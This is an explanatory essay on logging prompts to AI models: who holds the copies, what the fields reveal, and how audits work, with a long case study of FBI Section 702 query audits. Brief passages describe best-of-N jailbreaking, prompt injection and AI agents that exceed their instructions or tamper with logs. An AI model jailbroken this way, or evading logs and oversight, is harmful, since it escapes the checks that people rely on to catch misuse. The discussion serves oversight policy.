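# Should queries to powerful AI systems be logged, and by whom

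## What a query log records and whose queries it could cover

A query log is a record of the requests that people or programs make to a computer system. A query can be a database search, or a prompt to an AI model and the files and earlier messages sent with it. Some logs hold the full text of the request and the answer, while others hold only details such as who made the request, when, and which model answered. Hospitals and police forces have long logged who looked up which record. Companies that run large AI models now log prompts, mainly to find customers who misuse the models.

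People disagree about these logs because they can help prevent harm but can also cause it. A log can help a company find someone who is using a model to plan a cyberattack, or an AI program that has gone beyond its instructions. It also stores many people's private questions in one place, where a court, a thief or a curious employee might get access to them. People who know about the log may also stop asking lawful and useful questions, which is known as a chilling effect.

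### The path of one prompt

An engineer at a water company might open an office assistant that her employer buys from a software firm, attach an inspection report, and ask which of the pumps in it someone could switch off remotely. The software firm may rent the AI model through a cloud provider, and a separate AI company may have trained it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, distinguishes the developer who trains a model, the deployer who serves it, and the user who sends the queries, and notes that the developer and deployer are often different. Any of them may become a custodian, meaning whoever stores a log and controls access to it.

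The software firm saves the first copy in its application so that the engineer can return to the conversation. Before sending her question to the model, the firm usually adds earlier messages and its own standing instructions, so the model receives a longer query than she typed. The firm may also record each request to trace faults. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft industry standard for such records, treats the model's name and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as routine fields. Prompts and answers are optional, with a warning that they probably contain sensitive personal information.

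Two more copies can exist at the cloud provider. One belongs to the provider's customer, here the software firm. *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, explains how a customer can collect the full request and response for calls to AI models in its own account. Logging is off until the customer turns it on, and it misses calls that arrive through certain routes, so an empty log does not prove that nobody used the model.

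The other copy is the provider's own. Under AWS's *Data retention*, whether it exists depends on the model as well as the customer's settings. For Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, AWS keeps nothing, whatever settings the customer chooses. For Claude Fable 5 and its successors 5.1 and 5.2, AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and its staff may read them, but Anthropic does not receive them. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, AWS instead told customers that retained data would leave its security boundary. So the company that trained the engineer's model may have no copy of her question, whereas a customer who uses Anthropic directly leaves a copy with Anthropic.

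Around the time the model answers, a classifier, a program that is often a smaller AI model, scores the query or answer for signs of misuse. Microsoft's classifiers, for example, sort text into categories of harm and assign each a severity level. Such a check can run without storing the text. Microsoft says its content filters work in real time and store neither prompts nor answers, but a separate abuse-monitoring system may capture a sample of a customer's text for human review if it detects a likely violation.

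The model may then call a tool, such as a search of the water company's pump register. If an outside firm runs the tool, that firm receives part of the query and keeps it under its own rules. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visibility into AI Agents* that the deployer generally has access to all inputs and outputs, while the tool's operator has access only to what concerns its own service.

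For customers who use its models directly, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, distinguishes two kinds of stored data. Its abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts, answers and classifier results, and by default it keeps them for up to 30 days. "Application state" is the data a feature needs in order to work, and for some features it lasts until the customer deletes it. A retention period, the time before a custodian deletes a logged query, therefore applies to one copy and may not apply to others. Zero data retention is a contract term under which the AI company does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs after answering, subject to stated exceptions. One of OpenAI's exceptions is for images that its classifier marks as possible child sexual abuse material, which the company keeps for manual review. Zero data retention also does not remove copies held in the application or by the tool's operator.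 The term fits the most capable models even less well, and in September 2026 AWS (2026) announced a scheme under which eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 while their data stays in a cloud environment they control.

### One log entry, field by field

The table below is an invented log entry that combines what the different custodians might know about the engineer's query. In practice, a single custodian would rarely hold every field.

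| Field | Invented entry | What a reviewer can find out | What it reveals about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Northmoor Water, user 0417 | Whom to question or block, and what else the account asked | Identity and employer |
| Time | 14 October 2026, 02:13 | Whether the query came before or after an incident | Working hours and habits |
| Model version | Model 4.2, standard safeguards | Which abilities and restrictions applied | Little, apart from what the employer pays for |
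| Prompt | Which of these pumps could someone switch off remotely? | What the user wanted | Worries, plans, gaps in knowledge |
| Attached files | Pump inspection 2026.pdf | Where the facts in the answer came from | Confidential documents, often about other people |
| Tool calls | Searched pump register, opened four records | What the system did besides writing text | Which other systems the user can reach |
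| Output | Four pumps, with advice on securing each | Whether the user obtained anything harmful | Sensitive facts that the prompt did not contain |
| Classifier score | Cyber misuse 0.62, review at 0.80 | Why nobody looked at the query at the time | A suspicion, which may be wrong |
| Stated purpose | Winter maintenance, job 5512 | A claim to check against other records | Her work, or her excuse |

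A question about switching off pumps at two in the morning could equally come from an intruder with a stolen password or an engineer on night duty. The prompt alone cannot show which of them sent it, but the job number might, if the water company's files confirm it.

Real log entries are similar to this one. The AWS log that a customer can switch on contains the time, account, model, request, response and token counts. AWS fills in every field automatically except for optional labels supplied by the caller. Any stated purpose would have to go in those labels, so it is only as reliable as the outside record that supports it. In the account field, AWS records the identity that made the call. When an application sits between the user and AWS, that identity will often belong to the software firm's program, so the cloud provider could read the engineer's question without knowing who wrote it.

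The model version matters when something goes wrong. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose mortgage assistant steers a customer towards a loan that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable. The complaint reaches the bank's reviewers months after the assistant's launch. They need to know which version of the model was running, which standing instructions it had and who approved its release, none of which a transcript of the conversation would show. The model's name can also mislead, because the model that answers may not be the one the caller requested. OpenTelemetry has a separate field for each. At Fable 5's launch, for example, AWS explained how it would charge for harmful prompts that the system passed to Opus 4.8 instead.

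A record of attached files helps a reviewer decide whom to blame. Microsoft lists each file that Copilot opened in the audit records for its Copilot assistants, and flags any in which it detected a prompt injection, meaning instructions in a document that are meant to hijack the model reading it. Without that flag, a reviewer could blame the user for something the document's author wrote. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a history of tool calls may show that a message was sent without showing which request authorised the recipient or whether the message contained private data.

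Fields can also expire at different times. Under Anthropic's terms in late 2025, the company could keep a chat that its classifiers had flagged for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. A score could therefore stay on an account for up to five years after the chat was deleted, with no text to check it against.

### Content and metadata

A query log can record content, which is the prompt, files and output, as well as metadata such as the account, time and model version. It can also leave out the content. Microsoft's Copilot records list the user, the time, the files and the model version, and flag any jailbreak attempt, meaning a prompt that tries to get around the model's safeguards. They contain ID numbers in place of the messages. For assistants that customers build in Copilot Studio, Microsoft likewise logs only the conversation's ID, and a separate product tries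 to fetch the text. An investigator can start with these records and open a conversation only if something in its record justifies doing so.

The line between metadata and content is blurred, though. OpenAI classes a classifier's result as metadata, but the result is a judgement on the content and can reveal what it was about. A file name such as "Redundancies, March" also reveals a lot about what the file contains. Metadata is also weak evidence by itself. It can show that an account sent four hundred requests in ten minutes, but not whether they were an attack or a batch of invoices.

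### Logging, monitoring and auditing

Monitoring means that software or people examine queries as they arrive or afterwards. It does not require a log. Chan and colleagues compare a messaging app's filter, which can delete a harmful message at once, with its chat history, which someone can search later. They think real-time monitoring suits breaches of clear rules, because a deployer can act only on what it recognises at that moment.

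Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* introduced 30-day retention from June 9, 2026 for Mythos-class models, the company's name for its most capable ones. The change included business customers who until then had zero data retention. Anthropic justified it with the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. A single variation may look unremarkable, and only someone who has kept the series can see that it is unmistakably an attack. OpenAI also accepts that some serious risks show up only across several interactions, but its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a way to strengthen safeguards across interactions without OpenAI retaining prompts or answers. Customers who use it must set up storage under their own control, which suggests that they keep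 some record instead.

An audit is a later check of logged queries against a rule, by someone other than the person who made the queries. It requires a reviewer with the time and standing to apply the rule, so a company can store every prompt for years and never audit one. Auditors may also check the people who read the log. Anthropic says that only a small set of approved reviewers can read what it retains under the June 2026 policy, and that each access goes into a "tamper-proof" record that they cannot suppress or modify. That is a stronger claim than "tamper-evident", the usual term for a log in which others can detect a changed or deleted entry even if they could not prevent the change.

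### Four groups of users

AI companies already log queries from the public and business customers more widely than those from any other group, to detect misuse by people outside the company. Anthropic names state-sponsored espionage and data extortion among the campaigns it hopes to find. Nearly everyone in such a log has done nothing wrong, so the case for keeping it depends on how many of the few wrongdoers it helps find.

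The AI company's own staff are a much smaller group with greater access. Some work with models before release, or with the safeguards switched off for testing. The reason to log their queries is that an employee might use such a model to steal, sabotage the company's work or help an outside party, and a log that covers only customers would miss this. Chan and colleagues count models in purely internal use as deployed, and argue that visibility into them may be particularly important at organisations that society depends on, such as banks and cloud companies. But a company that logs its own staff keeps records that could be used as evidence against it.

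Government use raises questions of official accountability. An official who asks a model to rank benefit claims or sift a citizen's messages exercises public power, and the person affected may later want to challenge the result. Chan and colleagues point to older tools for accountability, including records of government decisions and freedom of information requests. Much of the practical evidence comes from the FBI, which for years logged its searches of communications collected under Section 702. This 2008 US law, which lapsed in June 2026, let agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants.

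AI agents are models that carry out long tasks through tools, with little supervision. A person may give one instruction and never see the many queries that follow from it. These queries are logged because the agent itself may misbehave, which requires a fuller record than a chat does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers record inputs, tool use, outcomes and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds the chain of authority: whose instruction started the task, which permissions applied, and which other agents the work passed through. The same paper notes that the US standards agency NIST has called for logs that resist tampering by the agents, and warns that a complete log becomes a high-value target because it contains personal data and intermediate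 reasoning. The custodian cannot always delete the log quickly, because harm done by an agent may be discovered long after the agent has stopped.

One query can belong to several groups at once, as when a civil servant runs an agent on a commercial service. The reasons for logging it then favor different retention periods. A search for outside misuse may need only a few weeks of text, while a citizen may challenge an official decision years later.

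Most of the technology needed to record all this already exists. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS all identify the accounts behind requests and trace what those accounts send. But Ansari also found that none of the twenty governance methods in the survey was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The remaining questions are whether a log catches or deters the conduct it targets, and whom people can trust to hold it.

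## How the FBI's searches were recorded, justified and audited

Between 2016 and 2021, FBI staff made many improper searches of Section 702 data, even though Justice Department lawyers regularly reviewed samples of their searches. The FBI then changed how its staff make, explain and get approval for a search, and by 2025 the lawyers were finding few violations. Official reviews describe each change and count the errors that remained, so this is an unusually well-documented test of what a query log can do. But the changes came so close together that nobody has managed to measure how much each one helped.

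### What the FBI may search for

Under Section 702, intelligence agencies order American communications companies to hand over the messages of selected foreigners abroad. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community. The agencies may not target Americans, but the data contains Americans' private communications because it includes messages between targets and people in the United States.

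The FBI receives only a small part of the data collected under Section 702. In 2025 it received data for about 3% of targets, those relevant to its own full national security investigations, according to the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog. The board's staff wrote the report, and the board did not vote on it. FBI staff search the data by name, phone number, email address or other keyword. A search is a U.S. person query if its terms are reasonably likely to identify a particular American, and in many cases the "person" is a company or association.

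Every search must meet a standard with three parts, which the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) sets out. (DOJ is the Justice Department, and the office is its internal watchdog.)

- **Purpose:** the searcher must be trying to retrieve foreign intelligence, which roughly means information about foreign threats or foreign affairs.
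- **Design:** the search term must be reasonably tailored to retrieve that information without unnecessarily retrieving anything else.
- **Justification:** the searcher must have specific facts that make the search reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence.

Suppose an agent finds an American engineer's email address in a suspected foreign spy's contact list and wants to know what the spy asked her for. A search for her address passes the purpose test because the agent is looking for foreign intelligence, and the justification test because the contact list is a specific fact. The full address is also narrow enough, whereas her surname alone would bring up messages about strangers. If the agent mistypes the address, the search fails the justification test because the agent has no facts about the address actually searched. An innocent search can also fail the purpose test. One FBI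 employee ran 43 searches to find spam and mark it as irrelevant, and the lawyers counted all 43 as violations because the employee was not looking for foreign intelligence. The FISA Court has since approved an exception for spam.

Whether a search meets the standard depends on what the searcher knew beforehand, not on what it found, so even a search that exposes a spy may be unlawful. An auditor therefore needs to know what facts the searcher had, and a log of names, times and search terms does not contain them.

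### How the rules changed from 2018 to 2024

For several years after Congress passed Section 702 in 2008, the Justice Department's audits of FBI searches found no significant problems. From about 2016, the auditors, lawyers in the department's National Security Division, found a growing number of violations. Many came from what they called "fundamental misunderstandings" of the standard. FBI staff would run a list of people through the data to see if it held anything damaging about them, giving one reason for the whole list and no facts about each person. A batch tool let them run many terms at once, so one bad decision could produce many improper searches.

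In October 2018 the FISA Court ruled that the FBI's search procedures, as its staff carried them out, satisfied neither the law nor the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. The court also objected to the FBI's records. The CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center, which also had access to the data, made their staff write down why a U.S. person query was likely to find foreign intelligence. The FBI did not, which limited what the Justice Department's lawyers could check. Outside advisers to the court proposed that FBI staff write down their reason before they saw the results. The court thought this would help auditors and make staff stop and apply the standard.

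In 2019, the FBI changed its software to ask users whether a search term identified a U.S. person. If they answered yes or probably, the software hid the contents of any Section 702 results until they gave a reason. Instead of writing a reason themselves, users could choose one from a drop-down list of common situations, such as a person's contact with a lawful target.

Serious violations continued. The department reported a batch search of people arrested in connection with the protests and unrest of summer 2020, and searches for people suspected of involvement in the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. It also reported batch searches of more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and searches for members of Congress. In each case the user had no specific facts suggesting the search would find foreign intelligence or, as the rules then also allowed, evidence of a crime. The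 searches about the protests and the Capitol, at least, must have come after the drop-down list, so having to pick a reason did not prevent them. In September 2021 the court questioned whether picking from a list amounted to the statement of facts that the FBI's own procedures required. An AI company that asked customers to choose a purpose from a menu would have the same problem, because a customer can choose a plausible category without giving any facts a reviewer could check.

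In the same opinion, the court criticised the FBI's handling of searches made only to find evidence of a crime. Since 2018 the law had required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of some of these searches. The FBI had never asked for one, although the department had reported several searches that needed it. The department also reported that over three months the FBI had made no U.S. person queries solely for evidence of a crime, a claim the court said "strains credulity".

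Many other violations were accidents. The FBI's software could search several databases at once, and it included Section 702 data unless the user opted out. The FBI chose this default so that staff would not miss signs of an attack, but some of them searched the data without realizing it. In June and August 2021 the FBI reversed the default in its two main systems, so users had to opt in.

From June 2021, an FBI lawyer had to approve any batch of 100 or more searches in advance. That autumn, the FBI dropped the list of ready-made reasons and made users write out the facts behind each U.S. person query. It issued new written guidance in November and introduced compulsory annual training in 2022. From March 2022, staff needed prior approval for searches about politicians, journalists, religious organisations and other sensitive subjects. The Deputy Director, the FBI's second most senior official,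 had to approve searches about politicians and the media.

Users still wrote the reason only after running the search, before they opened the contents, and they could look at metadata without giving one. The department's lawyers found several cases in which staff had used workarounds to read the contents without entering a reason. In September 2023 the FBI began to require the reason before the search would run, and it extended the requirement for lawyers' approval to batch searches of any size.

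By then the FBI had also introduced penalties, after members of Congress asked what happened to staff who broke the rules. Under the procedures of June 2023, employees who make a negligent search lose access to the data until they have retrained. After a second negligent search within two years, a lawyer must approve all of that employee's searches for between two weeks and a year. A third leads to a review of whether the employee should keep access. Suspected reckless or intentional violations go to the FBI's internal investigators.

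Congress wrote most of these measures into law in April 2024, in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, and added new ones. A supervisor or lawyer had to approve every U.S. person query beforehand, unless someone's life or safety was at risk. The Justice Department had to audit every search that the FBI identified as a U.S. person query, and to do so within 180 days of the search. With narrow exceptions, the act banned searches made only to find evidence of a crime. It also kept political appointees out of the approval process for sensitive and batch searches.

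Under these rules, an FBI analyst who wants to search for an American fills in a form and sends it to a lawyer, since the FBI chose not to let other supervisors approve such searches. Once the lawyer approves, the analyst opts in to Section 702 data, marks the search term as a U.S. person's, enters the lawyer's name and the approval date, writes out the supporting facts and runs the search. The FBI keeps a record of the term, the date, the user and the written reason. Each week the department's lawyers receive the new logs and begin to review them, and the FBI's own auditors check the same searches.

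### What the audits found after the 2024 law

The act also ordered the DOJ Office of the Inspector General to review the results. The office examined the year from April 20, 2024 to April 20, 2025. It interviewed 26 people and read court opinions, audit reports, approval forms and training material. It relied on DOJ lawyers' decisions about individual searches instead of judging any itself. Those lawyers had checked every search that FBI staff had marked as a U.S. person query.

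The lawyers had reviewed about 9,089 of these searches and found that 127 broke the rules, so 98.6% complied. Of the 127, 68 failed the three-part standard. In 37 of the 68, the user made a typing error. In 13, the user left out limiters, filters that confine a search to, for example, one type of case or a range of dates. In the other 18, the user did not have enough facts to justify the search.

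The remaining 59 searches met the standard but broke a procedural rule. In 49 cases the user had not obtained a lawyer's approval, and 23 of those came in the first two months after approval became compulsory. Three users cited a threat to life, which excused them from written approval, but gave too little explanation. The last seven searches concerned the news media and needed the Deputy Director's approval. The user had noted this on the form, but the lawyer who signed it did not remind the user, who then ran the searches without the Deputy Director's approval.

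About one in 500 of the searches (18 of 9,089) were unjustified in the ordinary sense. In most of these, the FBI did not have enough facts to connect the search term to a suspect, or the suspect to a foreign power. The lawyers found no search like the one for 19,000 donors.

These results have limits. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General refused to conclude from one year that the FBI's problems were over, given their history. The lawyers whose decisions the office relied on are independent of the FBI but belong to the same department, and they also represent the government before the FISA Court. They have no direct access to the FBI's search systems and work from the logs the FBI sends them. They would have missed any U.S. person query that the FBI had neither labelled as one nor recorded, unless it turned up in their separate sample checks. They can question a user or ask for case records,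 but they start from the reason the user wrote, so a false reason that fitted the case file might get past them.

A team of lawyers can read 9,089 searches in a year, each with a written reason and a clear legal standard to judge it by. An AI company could not do the same for every prompt its customers send, because there are too many and most come with no stated reason. The FBI's methods would be easier to copy for a small group of risky queries, such as those a company's own staff make with a model's safeguards switched off.

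### Why earlier compliance rates are not comparable

The FBI's compliance seems to have improved steadily. In the Justice Department's reviews, the share of searches that failed the three-part standard fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022 and less than 1% in the year after the 2024 law. But each figure comes from a different set of searches, and the FBI's internal auditors got different results for some of the same period.

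| Period | Who checked | What they checked | Met the three-part standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 to March 2021 | FBI's internal auditors | 2,159 sampled searches, some of data from other surveillance powers | 82% |
| 2021 | Justice Department lawyers | Searches from selected offices | About 90.6% |
| July 2021 to March 2022 | FBI's internal auditors | 558 sampled searches, some of data from other surveillance powers | 96% |
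| 2022 | Justice Department lawyers | Searches from selected offices | About 96.9% |
| April 2024 to April 2025 | Justice Department lawyers | All 9,089 identified U.S. person queries | 99.3% |

Before 2024 the lawyers usually reviewed a short period at each of 20 to 30 FBI field offices, and some small offices went four years between audits. The pandemic reduced the number of reviews further. With samples like these, one person can change the result. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board gives the example of the six months from December 2023, when 5.29% of the FBI's searches broke the rules. Most of those violations came from one analyst who had misunderstood the procedures, and without them the figure would have been 1.61%.

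Batch searches also distort the older figures. The board explains that if an analyst searches for 50 phone numbers in one batch and two of them fail the standard, all 50 searches count as violations. A few such batches would therefore make a year look much worse than if staff had made the same mistakes in individual searches.

The rise from 82% to 96% in the internal audits may partly reflect a change in how the auditors marked the searches. The second audit was meant to test whether the opt-in default, batch approval and new training had helped, but the department's lawyers said that the auditors had also become better at applying the standard between the two audits.

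FBI staff also made far fewer searches after 2021. If they mainly gave up the searches they had doubts about, the compliance rate would rise even if nobody's judgement improved. Even so, there was almost certainly a large improvement. Between 2019 and 2021, the lawyers found tens of thousands of improper searches among searches run in batches alone. They later found only 127 in a year when they checked every identified U.S. person query.

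### Which changes did the work

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General did not try to measure the effect of any one change, because the FBI had made so many in a few years. Between June 2021 and March 2022, the FBI introduced the opt-in default, lawyers' approval for large batches, written reasons, new guidance, annual training and approval for sensitive searches. It made these changes across the whole organisation, so no offices kept the old rules for comparison, and the evidence for the effect of each change is indirect.

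The best-known evidence for the opt-in default is weak. The FBI made about 3.2 million U.S. person queries in the first half of 2021 and 223,041 in the second half, a fall of 93%. In April 2022 the FISA Court, comparing three months after the change with three months earlier in 2021, said that the new default was the only apparent explanation for the drop. But the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that almost all the searches in the first half came from several huge batches run by one user, who was looking for potential American victims of a Russian cyber threat. The FBI had also begun to require approval for large batches in June 2021. The kinds of error that auditors found are better evidence. Accidental searches of Section 702 data had been a major source of violations, and the new default eliminated most of them. Users did not have to understand the rules better, because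 a search that excludes Section 702 data cannot break the rules for searching it.

The evidence for approving batches in advance is also good. Since the FBI extended the requirement to every batch in September 2023, the lawyers have found only a few batch searches that broke the rules. This was weak evidence at first, because staff almost stopped using the tool and ran only two batches in the first nine months. But they ran 3,486 searches in batches in the year to November 2025, about five times as many as the year before, and violations stayed rare. Approval suits batches because a lawyer can prevent hundreds of improper searches with one check.

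It is harder to tell how much lawyers' approval helped with single searches, but the remaining errors suggest it prevented some mistakes better than others. In 12 of the 13 searches with missing limiters, a lawyer had approved a properly limited search and the user then ran a broader one. Many of the typing errors probably also happened after approval, with the right name on the form and the wrong one in the search box. Software that ran the approved search straight from the form would prevent both kinds of mistake. FBI staff suggested building the forms into the search system, but the system is too old for that.

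Searches about foreigners raise more doubt about whether requiring approval improves compliance. They must meet the same three-part standard, but most offices do not require a lawyer's approval or a written reason for them. In a review of 19 FBI offices after the 2024 law, the lawyers checked 10,667 searches labelled as being about foreigners and found that 149 broke the rules. Of these, 64 were mislabelled. The other 85 were 0.8% of the total, close to the 0.7% of U.S. person queries that failed the standard. If approval and written reasons were the main causes of good compliance, searches about foreigners should have broken the rules noticeably more often. But searches for foreign suspects may be easier to justify, and training and the opt-in default cover both kinds of search.

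Approvers can also prevent searches that would have been lawful. Paul Abbate, the Deputy Director until January 2025, said he had turned down several requests for sensitive searches because of how they would look or because the FBI could get the information in a less intrusive way. Nobody can check his account, because the FBI records only the requests it approves. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General recommended also recording refusals. The FBI objected that this would take extra resources without giving Americans any more privacy. Yet without those records, an auditor cannot tell what share of requests the approver turns down.

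Written reasons probably helped by making users think about the standard before searching and by giving auditors something to check. The lawyers believe that the reasons reduced violations, and the Inspector General's office agreed. The history of the drop-down list supports this view, because the FBI had required a reason since 2019 and serious violations continued until at least 2021. But the FBI switched from the list to free text within months of introducing the new default and batch approval, so any of the three changes could have caused the fall in violations in 2022. One field office has gone further than the rules require, and since June 2023 has asked for a written reason and a lawyer's approval for every search, including those about foreigners. Staff there said that the work was manageable and that they liked the protection of a record made at the time.

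Penalties cannot explain the early improvement, because they began in June 2023, after the failure rate had already fallen to 3.1%. The FBI has also rarely used them. By November 2024 it had examined more than 800 cases under the new procedures, found six employees negligent, and sent one other case to its internal investigators. All six lost access to the data and had to retrain, and none was found negligent a second time. Any larger effect would have come from employees' fear of being penalized.

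Justice Department lawyers and the FISA Court, both outside the FBI, found most of the problems. The lawyers found the misuse of batches and the workarounds, and the court objected to the missing reasons and then to the drop-down list. But reviewing logs did not stop the violations by itself, since the lawyers had reviewed searches throughout the worst years. The reviews helped when their findings led the FBI to change its software and rules. The court could press for those changes because the government needed it to approve the search procedures every year. The auditors of an AI company's logs would need similar power to get a product changed, or they could end up reporting the same violations every year.

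### Where the law stands

Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, because Congress did not renew it, but collection continues for now. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that court orders issued under the law remain in force until they expire, and that the FISA Court continues to oversee them. Lawmakers and congressional aides say the court approved another year of surveillance in March 2026, although the government had not published the order by late June. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until March 17, 2027. After that, without a new law, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, which would require showing probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent.

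The legal duty to audit every U.S. person query was set to end earlier, no later than April 20, 2026. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General had recommended that the department's lawyers keep reviewing all of these searches whether or not the law required it, and the FBI said it would keep working with them on the reviews. The full audit may now depend on department policy.

A month after the law lapsed, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that lawmakers seemed in no hurry to restore it. In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the head of the CIA asked Congress to renew it. On November 18, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that supporters hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Negotiators had not yet settled whether the bill would include it. Two days later,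 *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) named two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, among those pressing for renewal before the new Congress took office.

The main dispute is over who should approve a search for an American's communications. More than 25 civil society groups wrote to Congress on November 12 to oppose adding the renewal to the defence bill and to ask for a warrant or other court order before such searches. The 2024 law left the decision to the FBI's lawyers and supervisors, with auditors checking it afterwards. A warrant requirement would have a judge decide before the search.

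## Searches that query logs missed

The 98.6% compliance rate for the year after the 2024 law covers only searches that the FBI had recorded and labelled as U.S. person queries. It excludes other FBI searches for Americans, because one tool ran searches without recording them and some users labelled searches for Americans as searches for foreigners.

### The participants filter

FBI staff do most of their Section 702 searches in an old program that the DOJ Office of the Inspector General calls System 1. Its advanced filter helped users review the communications of surveillance targets. A user picked a case file, or a target's phone number or email address, and could then choose from a list of "participants", the people who had been in contact with the target. The program then showed that person's communications. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order*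 (2025), which approved that year's Section 702 rules, adds that a drop-down menu also showed how often each participant appeared.

Suppose an agent is reading a suspected spy's messages and sees an American engineer among the participants. The agent would have needed a lawyer's approval and a written reason to type her address into the search box, but clicking on her in the filter brought up her messages without either.

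The Justice Department's lawyers concluded that each such click started a new search of the raw data, with the participant's account as the search term. The FBI had not considered the click a query, because it appeared to narrow down results the agent already had.

The lawyers learned about the filter around August 2024. They sometimes watch FBI staff use System 1 during office reviews and training visits. The Inspector General's office says the lawyers have periodically found functions that lead to violations, and it presents the filter as one of them. They could not have found it by auditing the log, because the filter left no entries there.

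The department promptly told the FISA Court, then took until early 2025 to decide that using the filter counted as a query. The FBI switched the filter off and rebuilt it to record each use and prompt the user with the standard questions. The FBI turned it back on later in 2025, after the lawyers approved the new version.

The rebuilt filter could not recover the missing search history. System 1 had never been set up to record each use, so the lawyers had no list of who had searched for whom and could not tell which users to question. In February 2025 they were still working with the FBI to find out whether other records of the searches existed.

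### What the missing searches do to the compliance figures

The department thought that "most, but not necessarily all" of the filter searches would have met the three-part standard, as long as the original search did. It reasoned that each filter search was narrower than the one before it. That is a good reason to think the searches passed the design test, but it is less convincing for the justification test. An agent with good grounds to read a spy's messages may have none for singling out the spy's dentist.

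The department also accepted that any filter searches for Americans had probably broken the procedural rules, since nobody had asked for approval or written down a reason. The lawyers found no sign that any of these searches concerned politicians or journalists, or were run only to find evidence of a crime, but they could not rule it out.

In Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, Brennan Center staff argue that the true number of U.S. person queries and the true compliance rate are unknown, because the official figures for both leave out the filter searches. They note that the government reported 5,518 U.S. person queries for 2024 and 7,413 for 2025. These totals count repeated searches for the same term only once, which is one reason they are lower than the 9,089 searches that the lawyers reviewed. Nobody has established how long the filter had been running before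 August 2024, so earlier totals may also be too low.

Both accounts can be right. The department estimated how many of the searches had a good reason, while the Brennan Center points out that nobody counted the searches. Without a count, the compliance rate covers only the searches on record.

Even so, the filter's design limited how bad the hidden searches could have been. Users chose from a list of people already in contact with a target, so they could not have used the filter to run the names of 19,000 campaign donors through the data. An agent could have used it to read a former partner's messages, but only if the partner was on such a list. Very large improper searches therefore probably did stop, but small-scale misuse could have gone unnoticed.

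### The unpublished ruling of March 2026

A year later the FISA Court objected to similar tools. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* reported that the March 17, 2026, ruling, which let the surveillance continue, also raised concerns about filters used by the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. According to The New York Times, the court held that narrowing a foreign target's messages to those of a particular American amounts to a U.S. person query, and it told the agencies to rebuild the tools. The administration was more guarded in its talking points for Congress, saying that the agencies' proposed approach "could present deficiencies" and that the government had until April 16 to appeal or correct the problems.

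The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), which summarises the press reports, says that the FBI had been using a second filter, similar to the one it had switched off, "seemingly with DOJ's blessing". The NSA and CIA reportedly had such tools too. If that is correct, the failure in 2026 differed from the one in 2024, when the overseers had not known that the filter existed. This time they apparently knew about the tools but disagreed with the court over what a query was.

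The government has not published the ruling, which makes it hard to say more about it. The government reviews significant FISA Court opinions for release within 180 days, so the deadline for this one was September 13, 2026. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence released the previous year's opinion two days before its deadline (ODNI, 2025). *Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling* (2026), an article from the privacy site VPNLab.io, summarises a WIRED report that Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff gave officials until November 6 to explain the delay. The article adds that another senator said the Justice Department is appealing the parts of the ruling that restrict its filters. On November 24 the privacy group EPIC sued to obtain the opinion.

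Wyden has also warned about a secret interpretation of the law. Sources told Mother Jones that this warning concerned a different classified opinion (*Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law*, 2026), so it should not be read as evidence about the filters.

### Searches with the wrong label

Even a search that the FBI records may not be fully audited. If the user labels it as being about a foreigner, it usually goes through without approval or a written reason, and the Justice Department's lawyers see it only if it is in one of their samples.

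In the year after the 2024 law, the lawyers examined 11,165 searches that FBI staff had labelled as being about foreigners and found that 66 of them, or 0.6%, were U.S. person queries. A single user relying on outdated guidance had made 37 of the 66. Most of the mislabelled searches had run without the required approval, and two were on sensitive subjects.

An error rate of 0.6% sounds negligible, but its importance depends on how many searches carry the "foreign" label. The number of such searches that would hide as many U.S. person queries as the 9,089 the lawyers reviewed is:

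9,089 ÷ (66 ÷ 11,165) ≈ 1.5 million

If FBI staff had labelled about 1.5 million searches as foreign and made mistakes at the same rate, the lawyers' audit of "every" U.S. person query would have covered only about half of those queries.

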